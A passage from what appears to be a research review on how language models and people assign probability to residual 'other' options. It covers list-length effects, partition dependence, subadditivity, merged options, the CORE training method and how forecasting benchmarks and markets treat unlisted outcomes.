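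Accuracy changed much less, falling from 85.3% to 81.4% with unrelated padding and by only 1.5 points with labels from the same set. The unrelated padding also moved the odds toward the rival on average. A user who checked only Jev's accuracy would have missed most of the effect on its probabilities.

The 253 unrelated labels together received 6.8% of the probability. If the original options' scores had stayed fixed, an "other" option that started at 20% would have ended at 18.6%. But if "other" started at 20% against a single named label at 80%, and their log-odds shifted by 1 nat, "other" would end near 8% or near 40%, depending on the direction. The second calculation assumes that "other" would shift as much as a named label, which the experiment didn't test.

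#### One yes/no question per option

Rajput and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label. This almost removed the dependence on the list. Even with 128 options, the ratio between two labels' yes-probabilities moved by no more than 0.02 nats. But the label with the highest yes-probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the same list (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 10.5). At 128 options the gap was 15.6 points (69.3% against 84.9%).

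Every text in this experiment had its right label on the list, so the results don't show whether all the yes-probabilities would be low when no label fits. Some might be high, since Jev answered yes too often on Denney and DiGiuseppe's attack labels.

Two smaller models help explain the loss of accuracy. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales, so it comes close to satisfying IIA. One added option moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. On the texts with a close rival, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. A model that scores each option separately can't use the rest of the list to rule anything out. The other model, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, received the options in an ordinary prompt, and one added option moved its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, more than twice as far as Jev's.

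### The same test on an open model, and a test by removal

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open model that also returns one probability per option. The lists held 2 to 35 options, and each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. IIA failed again, but the added options moved the odds toward the correct option in every condition, by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the list doubled in length. Those figures are from before the model's final rescaling, which divides log-odds by five in the version with the largest shift, so a user of that version would see a shift of about 0.4 nats. Unrelated padding moved Jev's odds the other way, so there is no general rule about which option benefits from a longer list.

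Khan and colleagues also derived how accuracy would change if scores were fixed. If the right option faces K − 1 equally strong wrong ones, the odds of a correct answer should be inversely proportional to K − 1. Laya's odds fell more slowly, in inverse proportion to K − 1 raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. For a model that is right 97% of the time with two options, the accuracy with twelve would be 75% if scores were fixed and 84% with a power of 0.75. The fitted rule was accurate to within about a point on most lists, but it overestimated accuracy by 5 to 11 points on a mixed list of 35 labels.

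Confidence was harder to predict than accuracy. The team asked Laya to compare the right option with each wrong one separately, then combined the results as if IIA held. The combined results predicted Laya's accuracy on the full list to within 4.7 points, but their predictions of the probability Laya gave the right option were off by 9 to 23 points on average.

Removing an option can also change the odds between the remaining ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question on the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, although the removed answer had almost no probability. If the remaining answers' scores were fixed, both figures would have risen slightly. Instead, "very important" fell, and the odds between the two went from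 12:1 to 5:1.

### Lists of up to 640 candidates

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses of accuracy. Models were given 5 to 160 candidates, exactly one of them correct, in tasks such as choosing a diagnosis from hospital records or the passage that answers a question. On diagnoses, where the lists went up to 640 candidates, GPT-5.4 got 98.5% right with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Three smaller models with public weights got about 9%, 2% and 0% right with 640. Guessing among 640 candidates would give less than 0.2%, so GPT-5.4 was still far more accurate than chance.

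Lin and colleagues also found that in one model, the average probability of the right passage fell from 0.88 with 5 candidates to 0.44 with 160, while that of the strongest wrong passage rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The other 158 passages shared about 0.34, compared with 0.01 for the other three on the short list. The odds between the top two fell from 8:1 to 2:1, but this doesn't clearly violate IIA. The strongest of 159 wrong passages is usually a better match than the strongest of four, so the odds would have fallen even if each passage's score had stayed the same.

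The length of the prompt explains only part of the decline. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed average accuracy by between −6.5 and +6.4 points, while adding 155 diagnoses cut the accuracy of the model Phi-4-mini from 85% to 9%. The irrelevant text is an incomplete control for length, because a prompt with 160 diagnoses runs to about 18,600 tokens. But accuracy also fell when models classified scientific papers, where 160 options fit into about 1,400 tokens.

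As the lists grew, the models increasingly favored candidates near the top. With 160 diagnoses, three models took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere. A residual option normally comes last, so a long list may disadvantage it regardless of its meaning. Lin and colleagues couldn't check this because their lists had no residual option. Averaging over shuffled lists, or choosing within small groups first, raised accuracy by about 20 points with 160 candidates.

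*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes newer systems, among them GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All eight models in its main comparison were less accurate on legal exam questions with 32 options than on those with 4. They also changed their answers more often when asked each question eight times with the options in different orders. Jev changed its answer on about 70% of the 32-option questions and 21% of the 4-option ones. The two sets contained different questions, however, so the 32-option questions may have been harder regardless of the number of options.

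### How often models pick a residual option from a longer list

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* compared lists of 5 and 11 options that always ended with "Something else". The models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered 300 school mathematics problems and 300 deduction problems. The table shows how often each model picked "Something else" when it was the right answer to every question.

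| Model | Mathematics, 5 options | Mathematics, 11 options | Deduction, 5 options | Deduction, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 95.7% | 83.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.3% | 1.0% | 23.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Four of the five models picked the residual option less often from the longer list in both subjects. The exception, Gemma, hardly ever picked it from the shorter list. In mathematics, the differences for GPT-4o and the two Llama models were not statistically significant. The longer lists also contained more numbers close to the true answer, so a model that settles for the least wrong option had more plausible choices.

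In some cases, lengthening the list reduced accuracy less when the right answer was named. GPT-3.5's accuracy on mathematics problems with a named right answer fell from 83.7% to 71.7%, a relative drop of 14%, compared with 32% when "Something else" was right. The wording of the catch-all option mattered only on the short list. GPT-3.5 picked "None of the above" on 32.3% of the five-option problems, twice its rate for "Something else", but with 11 options the two rates were 12.0% and 11.3%.

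GPT-4o's high scores overstate how well it detected that the answer was missing. On the five-option deduction problems, it picked "Something else" 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct on only 41.8%. A model may pick "Something else" because it worked out a wrong answer that also isn't on the list.

*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of list lengths. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, a list of 5 to 40 customer intents and told it to answer "unknown" if none applied. Every list left out 20 intents. The table shows how often ChatGPT answered "unknown" to requests with those intents, with and without example requests in the prompt. The last column is for UniNL, a smaller classifier trained for the task.

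| Listed intents | ChatGPT, no examples | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

None of the added intents was the right label for these requests, so "unknown" remained correct. Without examples, ChatGPT's use of it still fell by more than half, while its accuracy on requests with a listed intent fell by less than a third, from 96.4% to 67.3%. The examples helped a lot on short lists but hardly at all on the longest. UniNL also declined, which suggests that longer lists make the task harder for any classifier, perhaps because a request is more likely to resemble something on a long list. The paper doesn't specify whether the same 20 intents were unlisted each time, and changes in the selection could explain some of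 the unevenness.

Two other studies of intent classification had similar results. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) found that models became worse at separating out-of-scope requests from the rest as the list grew from one to five labels, and that this ability declined faster than accuracy on listed intents. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that all the language models it tested were better at detecting out-of-scope remarks in group conversations when the list of labels was shorter.

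These results show how often models choose a residual option, which can change much more than the option's probability. If "unknown" has 42% and the best label 40%, a model that always gives its top option answers "unknown". If a few extra labels bring "unknown" down to 38% and leave the best label at 39%, the model stops choosing "unknown", although its probability fell by only 4 points. The choice rate can also change less than the probability. GPT-4o's small drop in mathematics could accompany a large loss of residual probability on problems where "Something else" stayed just ahead. None of these studies measured a residual option's probability as the list grew. Rajput, Khan and Lin and their colleagues recorded probabilities but had no residual option, while the studies that had one recorded only choices or how well models separated the two kinds of request.

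## Does it matter whether an outcome is named or left inside "other"?

Cutting a cause from a list doesn't make it less likely. If someone deletes "empty tank" from a list of reasons a car won't start, "other" should gain whatever probability "empty tank" had, and the remaining causes should keep theirs.

People often break this rule. Partition dependence is a change in an event's assigned probability caused only by how a list divides up the outcomes, and psychologists have studied versions of it since the 1970s. The evidence on language models is newer. It is also less direct, because it mostly concerns options worded "A or B", which name the outcomes they contain.

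### Pruned fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a tree for a car that won't start. It had seven branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have been higher by the number of cars the first group had put under the three missing branches, but it was higher by only part of that number.

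The table shows what partial transfer means, using invented numbers and a shorter list.

| Cause | Full list | Two causes cut, full transfer | Two causes cut, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 40% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Starter motor | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Empty tank | 15% | – | – |
| Ignition switch | 10% | – | – |
| Other | 10% | 35% | 13.3% |

The last column rescales the three remaining options as if the two missing causes had become impossible. This satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is wrong here because "other" now includes those two causes. Someone who gave "other" 20% after the cut would fall between the two columns and still overestimate the probability of the battery and the starter motor.

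*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the missing probability. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count a corroded battery cable under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and, in separate tasks, had people think of causes and sort causes into branches. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity made the problem worse in some conditions.

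If availability is the main problem, knowing more about the subject should help, and it does up to a point. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that more knowledgeable people were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't move enough probability to "all other problems".

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person can find for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

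P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the support for description A. The theory's main claim is that a description that spells out its parts has at least as much support as a short description of the same event. "Starter motor, empty tank, ignition switch or anything else" covers exactly the same cases as "anything but the battery", but it brings more of them to mind.

Suppose "the battery" and "anything but the battery" each have a support of 40 (invented numbers). The battery then gets 40/80, or 50%. If the questioner lists the other possible causes and their total support rises to 60, the battery gets 40/100, or 40%. The probability of some other cause has risen from 50% to 60%, although nothing about the car has changed.

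The theory also predicts that separate judgments of several outcomes will add up to more than 100%. If three causes, including the battery, cover every case and each has a support of 40, the support for "not the battery" should be 80. But it might be only 60, because the phrase doesn't name the other two causes. The battery then gets 40 out of 100, or 40%. Each of the other causes also gets 40% when judged the same way, so the total is 120%. Psychologists call this subadditivity, because the whole gets less than the sum of its parts. With only two possible causes, each is the only alternative to the other, so the total stays at 100%.

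Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The mechanics had estimated frequencies, as numbers of cars out of 100, so they failed to allow for the missing branches even in the format where the theory predicts a smaller effect.

Naming part of an event doesn't always raise the probability given to the whole. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, review an exception in which people judged an event less likely after researchers split it into one unlikely case and a remainder. An option worded "other (for example, mice in the wiring)" might therefore get less probability than plain "other", perhaps because the odd example makes the whole category seem odd.

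### A pull toward equal shares

In 2005, Fox and Clemen described a bias that depends on the number of options and not on what comes to mind. They suggested that a person starts by giving each of the n options on a list the same probability, 1/n, then adjusts toward what they believe about each one, but not far enough. If w is the strength of the pull, then

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / n

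Suppose a person believes four outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pull moves each judgment halfway to 1/n. The table compares a list that names all four outcomes with one that merges the last two into "other".

| Outcome | Belief | All four named | C and D inside "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.367 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.225 | – |
| D | 0.10 | 0.175 | – |
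| C and D in total | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.317 |

C and D get 0.40 in total when the list names them and about 0.32 when it doesn't, because naming them gives them two equal shares instead of one. Both figures are above the person's real belief of 0.30. A short list can therefore give "other" too much probability. If the person's real belief in "other" were 5%, the same pull toward equal shares would move it to 19% on a list of three options and to less than 4% on a list of forty.

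The wording of a question can change n, the number of possibilities people consider, even when no list is given. Busemeyer and colleagues mention an experiment in which people gave a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday". The two sentences mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

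Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

Support theory and the pull toward 1/n both predict that outcomes get more total probability when a list names them than when it leaves them inside "other". A reminder of what "other" covers should reduce this difference if it arises because nobody thinks of the unnamed causes, but not if it comes from a pull that depends only on the number of options.

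### Do language models' stated probabilities add up?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models 24 pairs of events. Half were about English weather in 2025 and half about politics and society. The models stated a probability for each event alone and for combinations such as "rainy or cold", in a separate prompt each time. The researchers then checked equations that must hold whatever the weather is like, such as

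P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

The result was usually not zero, and the errors followed the same pattern as people's. Equations with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero. Those with one extra plus term, like the one above, came out too high, meaning the models gave the parts more total probability than the whole. Larger models deviated less, though none was fully consistent.

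Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It treats a judgment as if someone drew N examples from memory, then mixed in a mild prior assumption, with strength β, that the probability is near one half. The average judgment of an event whose underlying probability is θ is then

[N / (N + 2β)] × θ + β / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this equals 0.8θ + 0.1. If "rainy" has an underlying probability of 0.3 and "cold but not rainy" has 0.2, the judged values are 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 0.60. "Rainy or cold" has an underlying probability of 0.5, and its judged value is also 0.50. The sum is 0.10 higher because β / (N + 2β) is added twice when the two outcomes are judged separately and only once when they are judged together. The formula is equivalent to a pull toward 1/n with n = 2, since each question has two answers, yes and no.

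The pattern doesn't prove that models work like this. An older account, in which judgments are simply noisy, also predicts it, and a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce it too. Zhu and Griffiths favor their explanation because next-word prediction resembles Bayesian inference under certain assumptions, though they say one of these may not strictly hold for individual tokens.

Newer models seem to do better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rules of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's.

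### Ten linked questions

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a more controlled test on Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. For 100 items, the labels described whether a statement follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For the other 60, the labels described what a medical study found about a yes/no question.

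For each item they asked ten questions. Three asked whether a given label applied, three asked whether it did not apply, and three asked whether the answer was one of the other two labels. The tenth asked the system to choose among all three. Exactly one label applies to each item, so "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event and should get equal probabilities. The probability of "yes" should also average one third across the single-label questions and two thirds across the other yes/no questions, whichever label is correct.

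| Average probability of "yes" | If consistent | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 33.3% | 38.0% | 23.8% |
| "The label is not X" | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% |
| "The label is either Y or Z" | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% |
| Two single labels added together | 66.7% | 76.1% | 47.7% |

Jev's three single-label probabilities add up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. This is the subadditivity that support theory describes in people. Qwen3.8-27B shows the reverse pattern, with probabilities that add up to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items.

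These totals show that subtraction can give the wrong residual probability. Asking about each label separately and treating the rest of the 100% as "other" would give −14% for Jev and 29% for Qwen3.8-27B. The correct figure is zero for both, because the three labels cover every case. Jev's answers to the tenth question don't have this problem because they always sum to 100%.

A pull toward one half accounts for much of Jev's behavior. It would raise the probabilities of single labels from 33.3% and lower those of disjunctions ("either Y or Z") from 66.7%, and the two shifts imply pulls of nearly the same strength (w = 0.28 and 0.26). But it should also lower "not X" to about 62%, and Jev gave "not X" 67.4%. A pull toward one half can't explain Qwen3.8-27B's results, because that model's single-label probabilities moved away from one half.

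Qwen3.8-27B's errors also depend on how the researchers read out its probabilities. When it wrote its probabilities as text, its single-label answers averaged 34.2%, or about 103% over three labels. Its first-token results for disjunctions are the least reliable, because in 29.8% of them "yes" and "no" together received less than 80% of the probability. The errors remained large without those cases.

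#### No unpacking effect

"Not X" is the closest these questions come to "other", because it covers two labels without naming either. Naming them lowered the probability by 5.0 percentage points in Jev and 6.3 in Qwen3.8-27B, whereas support theory predicts an increase.

This is weaker evidence against the human pattern than it looks, because every question began with a paragraph that defined all three labels. The systems were shown Y and Z even when the question said only "not X", whereas the mechanics with a pruned tree had to think of the missing causes themselves. A model that fails to generate unlisted causes could still easily pass Li and colleagues' test.

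Wording could also explain a difference of this size. The team used only one phrasing each for negation and disjunction. They note another audit in which rewording a question changed Jev's answers as much as negating it did. Randomness in Jev's answers can't explain the difference, because its answers to identical questions differed by only about 1 percentage point on average.

### When "A or B" gets less than A

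In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested how merging two options on a list affects their probability. They used d3, a family of open decision models that answer questions about images, and 1,050 questions with three to six options each. They joined randomly chosen options with the word "or" and compared each merged option's probability with its members' total on the original list.

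One question asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog. The smallest model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When "upper left" and "bottom right" were merged into one option, that option got only 0.31, and the model picked "center" instead.

The example is extreme, but merged options typically received less probability than their members' total. Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model's average shortfall was 11.5 percentage points. The shortfall appeared at every model size.

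| Parameters | Average shortfall of a merged option |
|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 11.5 points |
| 2.2 billion | 9.0 points |
| 4.5 billion | 9.3 points |
| 8.4 billion | 8.7 points |
| 26 billion | 5.4 points |

The largest model did best, but size made little difference between 2.2 and 8.4 billion parameters. The smallest model's shortfall was similar on questions it originally got right (11.0 points) and on those it got wrong (12.2 points), so the shortfall isn't a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

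Large errors in both directions can also cancel out in an average. Noh and colleagues measured the probabilities that three ordinary vision-language models assigned to option tokens. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, had an average shortfall of 1.0 point, but 22.9% of its merged options got at least 5 points less probability than their most likely member alone.

In the smallest d3 model, 31% of merged options got less probability than one of their parts alone. Neither of the human theories described above would allow this. A pull toward 1/n can make "A or B" too small compared with the sum of its parts, but never smaller than A alone, and in support theory, adding B to a description of A shouldn't reduce its support. Noh and colleagues compare their results to human subadditivity, but this result is more like a different human error. In a 1984 study that Busemeyer and colleagues review, people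 read about a politically liberal woman named Linda. On average, they gave 83% to "feminist", 26% to "bank teller", and 60%, between the two, to "feminist or bank teller".

The d3 models do something similar. Noh and colleagues defined an option's strength as its probability divided by the total probability of the options they had left unmerged. A consistent model would give a merged option the sum of its members' strengths. The team compared four rules for predicting a merged option's strength, and the sum was the worst at all four model sizes. The geometric mean was best at the three smallest sizes, and the ordinary average was best at the largest, 8.4 billion parameters.

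Suppose a model gives A 60%, B 6% and C 34%, and a researcher merges A and B. A's strength relative to C is 60/34 = 1.76, and B's is 6/34 = 0.18. Adding these gives 1.94, which puts "A or B" at the correct 66%. Taking their geometric mean gives only 0.56, which puts "A or B" at 36%, lower than A alone, and makes C the top choice at 64%.

Taking the geometric mean of two options' strengths is the same as averaging their scores, because a decision model like d3 turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If A and B have scores a and b, a consistent merged option would need a score of log(eᵃ + eᵇ). This is always higher than both a and b, so an average is too low. The smaller models therefore seem to score how well an option's whole text fits the image, and half of "upper left or bottom right" doesn't fit.

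### Training a model to add up

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers doesn't fix the problem. After it, the smallest d3 model was right more often, but its average shortfall grew from 11.5 to 12.3 points. The model had become more confident on each question separately, and often gave almost no probability to a merged option that it didn't pick.

Noh and colleagues' method, CORE, trains the model on several versions of each question. Some versions reorder the options, merge them or split them into groups. Others drop an option or add one from an unrelated question. The model learns to match the same target distribution across versions, apart from the regrouping.

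A question asks how many curtains are in an image and offers the options 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer is 1. Suppose the untrained model gives 50% to "1", 20% each to "2" and "3", and 10% to "0" (invented numbers). CORE's target is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the untrained model's probabilities and 30% on a distribution that puts about 96% on "1". The target comes to about 64% for "1", 14% each for "2" and "3", and 7% for "0". If another version of the question offers "2 or 1" as a single option, the target for that option is 64 + 14 = 78%.

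The model then answers, and training samples 16 options at random according to the model's probabilities. Each sampled option a earns a reward of

log(target probability of a) − log(model's probability of a)

If the model gives "2 or 1" 31% when the target is 78%, the reward is log(0.78/0.31) = 0.92, and training raises that option's probability. An option with more probability than its target gets a negative reward. The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the targets.

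The second half of the formula was essential. In pilot runs without it, merged options that didn't contain the right answer got 3.7 to 5.2 times the total probability of their members. Calculating the error directly instead of by sampling gave nearly the same results, so the effect comes from the shared target rather than the sampling.

The table gives results for the smallest model. Partition violation is how much probability, in percentage points, would have to move between options to make a regrouped answer agree with the original one.

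| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Partition violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Correct answers | 66.6% | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Correct answers, kept close to the original model | 66.8% | 1.9 | 14.4 |
| The same, with regrouped questions | 69.0% | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| CORE | 67.1% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Regrouped questions alone reduced the violation to 9.4, so the shared target accounts for only part of CORE's improvement. But on the 8.4-billion-parameter model, adding regrouped questions to the same method didn't help (12.1 with them, 11.5 without), while CORE reduced the violation from 15.0 to 4.8. Across all five model sizes, CORE reduced the violation from 10.2–16.4 to 4.1–5.8, and accuracy rose by 3.2 to 6.3 points.

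A model could also become consistent by giving every option the same probability. CORE's model didn't do that, since the average probability of its top choice stayed at about 64%. The improvement also matters for decisions, such as when software acts on any option with a probability above 0.5. For 18.6% of merged options, the untrained model's answer would lead to a different action from the one its original answers imply. After CORE, this fell to 7.4%.

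There are some reasons for caution. The team chose CORE's settings in earlier experiments on the same questions used for evaluation, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. In the largest model, calibration error rose from 1.7 to 3.2. Some of what the model learned also depends on wording. Training used only "X or Y", and the method worked nearly as well on "either X or Y" and "one of: X, Y", but on "X / Y" the violation fell only from 17.9 to 11.7.

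Simpler remedies did little. Adjusting the smallest model's overall confidence reduced its violation from 14.8 to 14.6. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option reduced it to 11.6, although the same method had almost removed Jev's dependence on the rest of the list in Rajput and colleagues' experiment. A program could instead ask the original question and add up the probabilities of the options that were merged, but it would need a list of those options.

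### Why "A or B" is a poor stand-in for "other"

Nobody can make that list for "other". Its members are not named, so a model has to work out for itself what else could be true, and the fault-tree research suggests that people lose most of the missing probability at this step. "Upper left or bottom right" avoids the difficulty because it names both members. A model could therefore pass every test of merged options and still fail to consider an unnamed cause such as the immobiliser.

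Models might also lose less probability with "other" than with "A or B". If smaller models fail on "A or B" because they average how well its parts fit, they may not fail the same way on "other", which has no parts to average. "Other" is also a familiar last option in a list, and a model may have learned roughly how often it is right, whereas "2 or 1" is an unusual answer to a question about curtains. The 11.5-point shortfall is therefore not an estimate of how much probability models lose when outcomes go into "other".

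The outcomes that "other" covers also depend on the rest of the list, while "A or B" covers the same outcomes on any list. To give "other" the right probability, a model has to account for every listed outcome to determine which ones are left.

Broader labels fall between named outcomes and "other". A label like "left half" covers "upper left" and "bottom left" without listing them, but unlike "other", it indicates what they have in common. Noh and colleagues leave such labels to future work, though they cite a study by Joy of decision models that sort items into nested categories. In that study, a parent category's probability differed from the total for its subcategories.

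None of these model experiments moved an outcome between a named option and "other". The fault-tree design would be easy to copy by giving a model the full list of causes, then deleting two and measuring how much of their probability moves to "other". With the numbers in the first table, a consistent model would raise "other" from 10% to 35%, while one that only rescaled the remaining options would raise it to 13.3%.

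CORE in its present form would teach the wrong answer to that test. When it drops an option, its target spreads that option's probability proportionally across all the remaining options, which is right only if the dropped outcome can no longer happen. If the list ends with "other", the target would have to move all of that probability to "other" and leave the probabilities of the remaining named options unchanged.

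## How much probability do models give "other" in forecasts?

None of the forecasting studies and platforms covered here reports the average probability that models, people or markets gave to "other", or how often "other" came true. Part of the reason is that, under the studies' rules, a model can give a probability for "other" only if the question's author listed it as an option. In a forecast, "other" may have to cover outcomes that nobody can name yet, such as a win by a candidate who enters an election after the list of options was written.

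### When a question needs "other"

A football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal can end in a win for either side or a draw, so a list with all three outcomes doesn't need "other". A list of election candidates does need it if someone who isn't listed could win. Some questions have several right answers, such as "Which individuals will President Trump officially meet in 2025?" The probabilities for the listed people can then add up to more than 100%, so subtracting their total from 100% doesn't give the probability for anyone else.

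Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts, has multiple-choice questions for topics where exactly one option will occur, and the probabilities must sum to 100%. Polymarket, a prediction market, instead sets up a separate yes/no market for each outcome. A Yes share pays $1 if the outcome happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30%. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that the outcomes must cover every possibility and that only one can come true.

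Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets*, a page of the company's technical documentation, uses the example of the 2024 US presidential election with three outcomes: Trump, Harris and Other. A trader can exchange a No share in "Other" for one Yes share in Trump and one in Harris. If "Other" trades at 5 cents, a No share costs about 95 cents, so the Trump and Harris shares should also cost about 95 cents together. Otherwise traders could profit from the difference. When a language model gives three probabilities, no such trading pushes them to add up to 100%.

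### How "other" resolves

"Other" resolves Yes if the winner has no market of their own when the event ends. Polymarket can launch an event with spare slots, called placeholders, and later turn one into a market for a new candidate. "Other" then stops covering that person.

Suppose a Polymarket event lists Smith and Jones in January, and Lee joins the race in March. If Polymarket assigns Lee a placeholder and she wins, "Other" resolves No, even though she wasn't listed in January. The chance that the winner isn't listed today can therefore be much higher than the chance that "Other" resolves Yes. If there is a 20% chance that the winner isn't listed today, and three in four such winners would get a placeholder, "Other" has only a 5% chance of resolving Yes. A model without information about this rule might reasonably answer 20% and look badly calibrated.

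Polymarket's website hides placeholder outcomes until they have names, and Polymarket advises people not to trade "Other" directly because that option's definition changes. If traders follow this advice, the price of "Other" may also be a poor estimate of its probability.

Questions about numbers and dates can have a residual outcome too. Metaculus asked how high annualised core inflation in the United States would go in 2021, with an upper bound of 6.5%, and the question resolved as "> 6.5". It also asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, and that question resolved as "> March 29, 2022", meaning after the end of the range. Forecasters can put probability beyond a bound only if the question's author left it open. These outcomes are easier to think about than an unnamed candidate, because forecasters know which numbers or dates they cover.

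Metaculus annuls a question and scores no forecasts on it when events overturn one of its key assumptions. This could happen when a question assumes its list of options is complete but an unlisted option wins. Forecasts that gave the true outcome no probability would then go unscored, and a study of scored questions would underestimate how often lists are incomplete.

### What current evaluations record

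Prophet Arena is a benchmark that asks models to forecast events from prediction markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test models on 1,367 events with 72,136 yes/no markets in total. The prompt tells models to give probabilities only for the listed outcomes and not to invent others. It doesn't require the probabilities to sum to one, because some events can have several true outcomes.

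A model can therefore assign probability to an unlisted outcome without naming it. One question in the paper is which song topped the Billboard chart in July 2023, with three songs listed. Prophet Arena's Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower is better. If a fourth song had been number one, all three markets would have resolved No. A model that had given the three songs 60%, 30% and 10% would then have scored 0.153, and one that had given them 50%, 25% and 5% would have scored 0.105.

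But it is hard to tell from the numbers alone whether the second model's missing 20% stands for a fourth song or the model just failed to make its numbers add up. The model could explain the gap or name a fourth song in the three-sentence rationale that the prompt also asks for, but Prophet Arena scores only the probabilities.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the probabilities added up to one on events where exactly one listed outcome had to occur. All 21 model configurations passed on at least 99.3% of these events. The paper gives no corresponding figure for incomplete lists, and this check doesn't show how the models handle them, because a model that always made its probabilities sum to one would pass every time and still leave nothing for an unlisted outcome.

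Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, used much the same instruction with four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their 2,650 questions are yes/no markets from Polymarket, such as whether Anna Sawai won an Emmy for best drama actress. In that question, "No" acts as a residual option because it covers every other possible winner. An evaluator can see the probability the model gives to someone else having won, but not how much of it belongs to people whom a full list would have left out. The 1,350 forecasting questions had not resolved, so the study could not test calibration on them and instead compared the forecasts with market prices.

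LEAP, a method for turning evidence into a forecast, rules out unlisted outcomes by definition. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, define a single-choice forecast as a probability distribution over K given options, exactly one of which is correct. A language model judges how well each piece of evidence fits each option, and a formula combines the judgments. In its simplest form, it is Bayes' rule:

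P(option k) ∝ prior(k) × L₁(k) × L₂(k) × …

where Lᵢ(k) is the probability of seeing evidence item i if option k is correct. An outcome that isn't among the K options has no prior, so no evidence can raise its probability.

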